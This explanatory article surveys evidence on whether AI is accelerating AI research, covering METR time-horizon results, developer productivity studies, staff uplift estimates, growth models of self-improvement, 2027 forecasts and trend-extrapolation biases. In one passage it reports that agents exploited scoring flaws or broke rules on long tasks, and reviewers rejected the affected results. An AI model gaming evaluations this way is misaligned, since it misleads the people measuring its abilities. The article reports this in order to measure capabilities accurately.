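METR tried to narrow the gap by updating its test suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, evaluates public models on a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The old trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

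If that week is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figure, it is about 18 times the 133 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data. The gap at 50% would be just over half the gap Naam finds at 80%.

The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Kapoor, the computer scientist who helped develop the view of AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

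Success on checkable tasks has therefore carried over unevenly to other work so far. Training by trial and error is much harder when, for example, nobody will know for months whether a research direction was worth choosing.

Experiments with research agents fit this pattern. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

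METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR let the models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from an already highly tuned record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which would have cost $2,500 and $3,750 at the human rate. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. Even the better models were at best competitive with people on small budgets, although newer models may do better.

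### What developers produce with AI

Measures of real output avoid the problem of choosing test tasks, but some track value more closely than others. METR's 2025 trial measured how long 16 experienced developers took on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and the developers took 19% longer on those tasks.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025, but it is a poor guide to tools from late 2026. The result was surprising even at the time, because METR had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the developers' tasks were about that long. METR (2025) suggested that automatic scoring had made the model look more useful than it was.

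By February 2026, a follow-up had suggested that AI was making developers faster. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the experiment less reliable.

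Later studies found large increases in activity. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Counts of pull requests and coding activity can overstate the gain, because an agent can split one change into several pull requests or write code that nobody needs. Release counts can understate it if the extra work goes into improving each release.

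Code counts have the same weakness inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift of more than two times for individual researchers. The uplift is smaller than the increase in code because code is only one input to research. For example, if research output were proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double it.

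OpenAI offers modest evidence that agents do useful work. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Each researcher also ran more experiments, although the company's computing power had grown too. Tests of experimental tools that once took several days now take one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Agents are speeding up parts of research, but these figures don't show how much sooner a better model will arrive.

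### What staff say about their own productivity

The largest claims come from people's own estimates. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express reports that the figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR called such reports "challenging to interpret", as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

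In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing an uplift of 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8, which is enormous. But nobody knows whether the error stays at 1.5 when people run many agents at once, and it could easily be larger.

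The phrase "12 times as productive" is also ambiguous. Suppose an engineer asks agents for ten analyses she would never have done by hand. They might have taken her two weeks, but if only one affects a decision, AI has not made her two weeks more productive. People may also think first of the tasks AI speeds up most. Someone who spends half the week coding and now codes 12 times as fast can finish the same week's work in 54% of the time, an overall speedup of 1.8 times.

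OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff on what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. An uplift of 12 would justify giving up 92% of the team. The comparison is loose, because the companies use different models and colleagues contribute knowledge that is hard to replace. Still, a sevenfold difference suggests that the two questions measure different things. OpenAI's question is better because it is harder to exaggerate the uplift when saying how many colleagues you would give up than when reporting an impression.

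In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). This is good evidence that the agents are valuable to the people who use them, but it doesn't measure how valuable.

### Counting discoveries

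If AI is making research faster, finished results should eventually appear more often. In another METR note, from August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. This method doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark tasks or on people's opinions of their own work.

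But discovery counts respond slowly and are noisy. If a field normally produces 20 notable results a year, chance alone gives each year's count a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the difference between two years' counts a standard deviation of about 6.3. A rise from 20 to 30 would therefore be weak evidence of a faster rate, while a rise to 40 would be hard to attribute to chance. Even then, the count might have risen because researchers searched harder or published smaller results. Counts of software flaws are especially hard to interpret, because a sudden increase can mean that AI has made flaws easier to find or that more people have started looking.

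Public records also leave out most of what AI companies learn about building models. One company could double its research speed without changing these records for some time. A burst of AI-written proofs could also raise the number of recorded mathematical results without speeding up work on the next model.

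## Whether AI can keep speeding up its own development

AI agents already write code, run experiments and monitor training at the companies that build them. If they help produce a better model sooner, that model can take over more of the work, and its successor may arrive sooner still. Some researchers expect this loop to make progress faster and faster. Progress could also settle at a faster but steady pace, or the speedup could fade.

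Naam points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself unaided. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, uses "weak recursion" to describe a technology being a key input to its own production. The writer considers that normal, but opposes handing control of AI development to AI. The evidence so far is mostly about weak recursion. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people.

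### One turn of the loop

Each cycle begins when a company gives its researchers a new model. The researchers use it to come up with ideas, write code to test them and interpret the results. Some tests reveal a better method, such as a way to get the same ability from less computing power. The company trains its next model with that method, and usually also with more computing power. If the new model is better at research than the last, the next cycle goes faster.

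Each round of AI development involves several kinds of work. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists theorists, coders, engineers who scale up small prototypes, people who look for new training data, and safety teams. AI will probably speed up some of these jobs much sooner than others. Coders may soon stop writing code by hand, but it could be a while before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised papers.

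Steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how often new AI models can arrive. Suppose a model takes 120 days to develop, with 60 days of research followed by 60 days of training and checks. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, development still takes 66 days. But each AI model could be a bigger improvement than the last, so growth models track how fast the methods improve instead of counting new AI models.

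### When the loop speeds itself up

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing. Doubling *A* is worth as much as doubling the computing power. Let *R* be research input, which includes both labour and experiments. Economists commonly describe this kind of progress with the equation

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research. At λ = 1, twice the research makes methods improve twice as fast. Below 1 the gain is smaller, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

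Without help from AI, *R* grows because companies hire people and buy chips. Progress is steady when this growth exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, which happens when *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *R*. Even steady progress therefore requires more and more research.

Now suppose AI does the research, and *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes *c* × *A*^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research. The table sets λ at 0.8 and assumes that the first doubling of *A* takes six months.

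| β | Course of progress | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Speeds up | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.8 | Steady exponential | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.0 | Slows down | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that *A* would become infinite after about 46 months. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, so the equation can describe how a take-off begins but not how it ends. Its results are also very sensitive to β, and data on how quickly ideas in AI get harder to find are incomplete.

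### Why experiments weaken the loop

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple way to combine the two, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, is

*R* = √(*L* × *E*)

where *L* is labour and *E* is the computing power available for experiments. Quadrupling the labour alone only doubles *R*. If AI labour grows in proportion to *A* while *E* stays fixed, the growth rate becomes *c* × *A*^(λ/2 − β), so progress speeds up only if λ is more than twice β. In the first row of the table, λ/2 is 0.4 and β is 0.6. The loop that would have sped up now slows down, and the ten doublings take 121 months instead of 35.

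A "software-only singularity", a take-off driven by better methods on roughly fixed hardware, would have to meet this higher threshold. The threshold is higher still if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. A more general formula, *R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), accounts for how well one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, extra labour helps less and less unless computing power grows too.

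| Labour, with experiment computing fixed | Research input, Cobb-Douglas | Research input, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5.7 |

The last column would rule out a software-only take-off, but its ceiling depends on the starting point. For a company with today's chips and a single researcher, the same formula implies that no amount of hiring could raise output more than 5.7 times, which is absurd. Better methods also reduce the compute that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps less with ideas that researchers can only test at close to full scale, because full-scale runs keep getting larger.

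### How much faster researchers must be working

AI capability depends on training compute as well as methods, and developing methods takes experiments as well as labour. So if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates the uplift in three steps.

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply together, so their growth rates add. If AI makes overall progress *m* times as fast while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve

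*k* = *m* + (*m* − 1) × (growth of compute ÷ growth of methods)

times as fast. If compute and methods used to contribute equally, doubling overall progress means that methods improve three times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step converts the speed-up in methods into the increase in labour it requires. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula above, labour must rise by a factor of *k*², or 4 to 9 times. The table applies both steps to the range of speed-ups that METR considers plausible, using Ho and colleagues' estimate that methods contribute a little over half of progress.

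| Overall progress, sped up by AI | Methods improve | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times as fast | 2.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3 times | 4.7 times | 22 times |

In her third step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Suppose research input used to grow by 50% a year and methods now improve 2.5 times as fast. Research input then has to grow by a factor of 1.5^2.5, or about 2.8, each year. If extra AI labour supplies all of the difference, the required uplift starts at about 6, reaches 11 after six months and 21 after a year. Cotra estimates that the uplift today is "maybe" 10, but says it could be substantially higher or lower.

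Cotra imagines a tenfold uplift as researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because people in a team duplicate work and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Each assumption affects the result:

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
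|---|---|
| Training compute did not start growing faster | Compute explains part of the speed-up, and the uplift is smaller |
| Methods supplied about half of past progress | If they supplied a quarter, doubling progress takes a 25-fold uplift; if three-quarters, 5.4-fold |
| Labour and experiments matter equally | If labour has a weight of 0.7, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 2.7 to 4.8; at 0.3 it becomes 10 to 39 |
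| Experiment computing followed its old trend | If it is twice as high as the trend implies, the range halves to 2 to 4.5 |
| Labour can partly replace experiments | With ρ = −0.4, the range is 5 to 22 |
| Twice the research input doubles the pace (λ = 1) | With λ = 0.8, the range is 6 to 16 |
| Ideas get harder to find | If they don't, the range stays at 4 to 9 |

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 agrees well with the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement is weak support, because wrong assumptions could change the calculation's result several-fold in either direction, and METR considers the staff reports very weak evidence. Kwa (2026) infers an uplift of more than two from Anthropic's code counts. Others at METR dispute that estimate, and it establishes less. On Cotra's model, a twofold uplift makes methods improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.2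 times as fast.

### What is speeding up Anthropic's progress

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez, host of a podcast by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, describes the parts METR could share. Scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Researchers working on several parts of the training process see early signs of Claude doing major research on its own. One said people now find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

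The timing is consistent with AI having caused the acceleration, but hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have started it. In favor of AI, METR argues that these other causes cannot explain why the acceleration has lasted.

Hyperdimensional reports that some sceptics criticised the lack of empirical rigour, while others observed that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. It names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics. METR found that training compute did not start growing faster, but this does not fully answer the point about spending, because a company also buys chips to run experiments and AI agents.

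The two explanations also overlap, since AI agents need chips to run on. If AI quadruples research labour while the company doubles its experiment computing beyond the old trend, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a research input of 2.8 times its old level. Without AI it would have been 1.4 times, so AI accounts for 77% of the gain. Without the extra chips it would have been 2 times, so the chips account for 45%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more productive. METR's 80% could therefore be right even if extra spending was also important.

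The philosopher Toby Ord objects instead that allowing for a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview reduces the speed-up in the scores to about 1.4 times. If AI caused 80% of that, the labour uplift needed is only about 2.5. Rodriguez cites a reply from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. She also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

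Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish is more cautious than METR. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that the company can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than 2. METR analysed the private data and got 1.97, according to Rodriguez. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that takes effect at exactly 2 leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic has since told investors, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

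### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI research work by how much of it Claude does. The share that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so misjudgements by those models could distort the result.

A 26% share does not by itself imply a large uplift. If researchers no longer had to spend any time on 26% of their work and did the rest at the old speed, they would be about 1.35 times as productive. A fivefold or tenfold uplift would have to come mostly from faster work on the tasks that people still lead. Such a speedup would be compatible with METR's finding that AI mainly assists, but the index can't confirm it.

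Two readings are too few to show whether the rise will follow a straight line or an S-shaped curve. A straight line through them reaches 90% in late November 2027. An S-shaped curve, taking the first reading as exactly 1%, reaches 90% around February 2027. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Todd expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, and they could hold up the rest.

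### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The growth model gives a way to test Naam's claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. In the model, the loop's strength is λ/β multiplied by the percentage rise in research input when *A* rises by 1%. A strength of 1 or more means the loop can sustain itself without growth in staff or chips. Read this way, Naam's claim implies that the loop's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2.

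Even a weak loop raises the pace permanently. If staff and chips keep growing as before, a loop of strength *s* eventually makes methods improve 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as they would without it. With Naam's range, methods would improve 11% to 25% faster. Doubling overall progress requires methods to improve about 2.8 times as fast, and sustaining that would take a strength of about 0.65. METR's estimate therefore conflicts with Naam's if the faster pace lasts, although a strength of 0.65 is too low for the loop to run away.

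The two estimates could both be right if the current speed-up is temporary. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by a fixed factor and then provides no further boost. Methods immediately improve faster, but researchers also reach the harder problems sooner. If research input otherwise grows by 50% a year and λ is 1, an initial speed-up of 2.5 times falls to 2.0 after six months, 1.7 after a year and 1.4 after two. A year of fast progress is therefore too short to show that the loop sustains itself. Seeing whether the pace holds up while AI's contribution to research is not growing would be much more informative.

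Although their conclusions differ, Naam and Cotra both think ideas get harder to find, and Naam writes that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. They disagree about how strongly AI's help grows as it improves. Naam draws partly on OpenAI's data, while Cotra relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some of the disagreement may come from real differences between the companies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR published in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe a new paper on the same issue, which models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

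### Forecasts for 2027

After METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward sharply. Lifland and colleagues take the assessment to imply that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

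Their methods give a range of dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
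| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The first three methods give dates in 2027 or 2028 without counting any further speed-up from automation, so the forecast doesn't depend on such a speed-up. It assumes that the recent pace will continue and that the measured skills are the ones a company needs to replace its researchers. The methods also share much of their evidence, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to.

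The February date needs the most caution. The group discards every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate, which leaves only a small set of fast ones. If METR's estimate is too high, because of a one-time jump or a slow earlier period, the filter keeps the wrong futures. The group also tried requiring a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, which gave later dates because growth since then was less steep than in most of the fast runs. The group warns that it published quickly and may have made errors, although it thinks mistakes are very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

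The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to Rodriguez. Cotra reaches a similar date by extrapolation, but calls the method naive. These forecasts depend on research gains continuing to compound after AI has taken over most of the work. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion.

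### Chips, power, money and data

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back Anthropic in the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in the conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits, so outsiders can't check which one came closest to holding the company back.

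Over a longer period, growth in computing power could slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how this would affect the length of tasks AI can complete, known as its time horizon. Time horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, and the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon, so a doubling time of four months would become eight. The paper partly supports its model by comparing Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models, in which the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. But the model assumes there will be no software-only singularity, so it can't be used as evidence against one.

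Limits on spending could cause such a slowdown. Suppose a company wants four times as much computing power each year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much as the year before. Its spending must then grow by a factor of nearly 2.9 a year, so $20 billion becomes about $470 billion after three years. Leading companies' combined revenue grew faster than that in 2025, and Todd notes that more revenue pays for more computing power, which creates a second feedback loop in addition to the one through research. If revenue growth fell to 1.5 times a year and spending followed it, computing power would grow only 2.1 times a year. That is about half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, and under the compute-slowdown model the doubling time would lengthen from four months to about seven and a half.

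Electricity demand grows in a similar way. If computing grows fourfold each year and chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, power use still nearly triples annually. A company needs only minutes to copy an AI that does research, but power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build. AI might eventually shorten those projects, but it could not do so as quickly as it speeds up programming.

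Companies must also divide their chips among training the next model, running experiments, running AI systems that do research, and serving paying customers. A company that gives more chips to research may improve its methods faster, but it earns less money to buy more chips.

Data matters most where answers are hard to check. In programming and mathematics, models can generate their own practice problems and test their answers, so more computing can partly replace new data. Computing can't replace data in this way for research judgement, because feedback is slow and there are few large experiments to learn from. Better models could learn more from each experiment, but improving their judgement would still require waiting for results.

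## How extending a trend line goes wrong

The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 come mostly from extending recent trends. Most people who guess what AI will do next year also extend recent trends, but without a formula, and people who extend growth by eye tend to draw the curve too straight.

### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew by a constant factor, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Ninety per cent gave answers below half the correct value. According to Wagenaar and Timmers in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), people recognised that the series was multiplying but typically used less than a fifth of the exponent. In the example above, each number is about 2.7 times the last, so five steps after 148 the series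 should pass 22,000, but someone who used a fifth of the exponent would guess about 400.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that more data made people's guesses worse. They showed 128 psychology students the same curves as three, five or seven numbers, and the guesses from seven numbers were about a third as high as those from three. Closely spaced numbers differ by less, which may make the growth look slower. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) that people did much better with a shrinking series.

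How growth is described also affects how much people underestimate it. In March 2020, *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) asked 227 Swiss university students how many cases a disease would reach in 30 days, starting from 974. Half read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other half that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. The right answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. More than four in five students in each group believed the others had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias did not protect them from it.

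*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found the same error with real figures. Americans who estimated the coronavirus cases of the previous five days understated the growth by 46%. In another experiment, people who forecast the next 15 days in three-day steps reached a final number 173% higher than people who guessed it directly. Wagenaar's earlier experiments had found no benefit from small steps, but in this experiment each step matched the doubling time participants had just read.

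Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that people are also overconfident in their answers. A pocket calculator corrects their arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works.

Someone following AI should therefore think in doubling times and work forward one doubling at a time. But in most of these experiments the researchers chose the curve and so knew the right answer, whereas nobody knows which curve AI will follow. The bias is a reason to distrust a low guess made by eye, but it isn't evidence that an exponential trend will continue.

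### A line and a curve on METR's chart

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. A straight line through these two points rises 154 minutes in 164 days, or 0.94 minutes a day, while an exponential doubles every 89 days. The table compares both projections with METR's later results, in minutes.

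| Model | Straight line | Constant doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late November 2025 | 316 | 498 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early February 2026 | 385 | 878 | 719 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 450 | about 1,500 | at least 960 |

In November, the linear extrapolation looked almost perfect, while the exponential one was 56% too high. Ten weeks later, the linear extrapolation was 46% too low and the exponential one was 22% too high. By April, the linear extrapolation was less than half of METR's lower bound. A line can stay close to an exponential for about one doubling, and over such a short period, noise can easily determine which fits better.

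The February result of 719 minutes includes METR's March 2026 correction, but the figures of 60, 214 and 320 minutes do not. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says METR first reported about 14.5 hours (870 minutes) for Opus 4.6, which is within 1% of the exponential forecast. Most of the apparent overshoot in February could therefore come from comparing an old forecast with a corrected result, but this cannot explain the overshoot in November.

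The near miss and the near hit are both weak evidence because the error bars are so wide. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes. The exponential would predict about 4 hours for February if the true figure were 117 minutes, and 80 hours if it were 480. The realistic range is somewhat narrower, because the estimates for different models share many of the same errors, but two points are still far too few to choose a curve.

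The same three models seem to speed up on METR's older set of tasks and slow down on the newer one. On the older set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes and GPT-5 scored 138. A straight line through those two scores predicts 193 minutes for Opus 4.5, and an exponential predicts 251. Opus 4.5 scored 289, above both predictions.

### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

Schonger and Sele note that exponential models can describe many natural and social processes "at least for some periods of time." An epidemic runs out of people to infect, for example, so a logistic curve may describe it better in the long run. If *E* is the exponential that the logistic curve follows at the start and *K* is the ceiling, the logistic curve is

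*L* = *E*/(1 + *E*/*K*)

The shortfall from the exponential is therefore *E*/(*K* + *E*), which is tiny at first.

| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic, as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 400% | 80% | 80% |

When an exponential reaches a tenth of the logistic curve's ceiling, the logistic curve is only 9% below it. METR's intervals for single models often extend a factor of two in each direction, and the gap between the curves does not get that large until the exponential reaches the ceiling. If the exponential doubles every four months, that takes only another 13 months. Data from several models can reveal a slowdown sooner, but fitting an exponential to logistic data tends to produce a slightly slower exponential, which hides part of the difference.

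The doubling time also gives little warning of a ceiling. When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is 10% lower than at the start, so a doubling time of 131 days becomes 146. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, which includes both.

Suppose two logistic curves have ceilings of 100 and 10,000 hours. When the exponential reaches 10 hours, the curves are at 9.1 and just under 10 hours. Five doublings later, the exponential is at 320 hours, and the curves are at 76 and 310. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the ceiling, and the early data provide almost no information about where it is. The same problem arose in the reanalysis that found three shapes fitting METR's data about equally well. A forecaster who believes in a ceiling needs some other reason for it, such as a shortage of chips.

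### When the test runs out

Benchmark scores flatten near 100% even if the models keep improving at the same pace, and mistakes in the answer key can flatten them sooner. On a chart, this saturation looks like a slowdown in AI.

A time horizon has no such cap, so saturation causes different errors. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) takes the results for Opus 4.6 and changes every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The resulting hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. This happens because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a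 shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the lengths of the other 26. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include many that METR overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam are likely to include some who were lucky. One attempt to correct for this lowers the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring or otherwise broken the rules.

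Most of these errors push the newest time horizons up, so saturation can make progress seem to speed up when it is measured by time horizon and slow down when it is measured by percentage score. Cutting a horizon by 30% removes about half a doubling, or two months of progress if horizons double every four months. That would matter a great deal in a comparison of two models released ten weeks apart, but little in a trend fitted to six years of data. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly notes that the trend over several years is visible, but that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, overlap substantially.

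A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon. The horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when only METR's private tasks are counted, mostly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older task set had only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range where most of the progress in 2025 took place.

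### When the yardstick changes

When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Over two years, the horizon grows 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one. METR thinks the new tasks are better but measure a slightly different trend.

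Mixing scores from the two task sets is worse than using either set alone. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubles every 188 days on the new tasks and every 102 days on the old ones. Combining GPT-5's score on the old tasks with Opus 4.5's score on the new ones gives a doubling time of 90 days, shorter than on either set alone.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow tend to vary less between benchmarks than estimates of the horizons themselves. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and reports horizons of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and almost 38 hours for Opus 4.6, about seven and three times METR's figures, respectively. But its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's for the same period. A forecast of how many times longer the horizon will be next year is therefore more reliable than a forecast of its length in hours.

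Whether a model appears to break from the trend can also depend on the success rate used. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 makes a surprisingly large jump at a 50% success rate but lies roughly on the straight line through OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. Over the longer run, METR finds the two trends very similar, according to Metavert.

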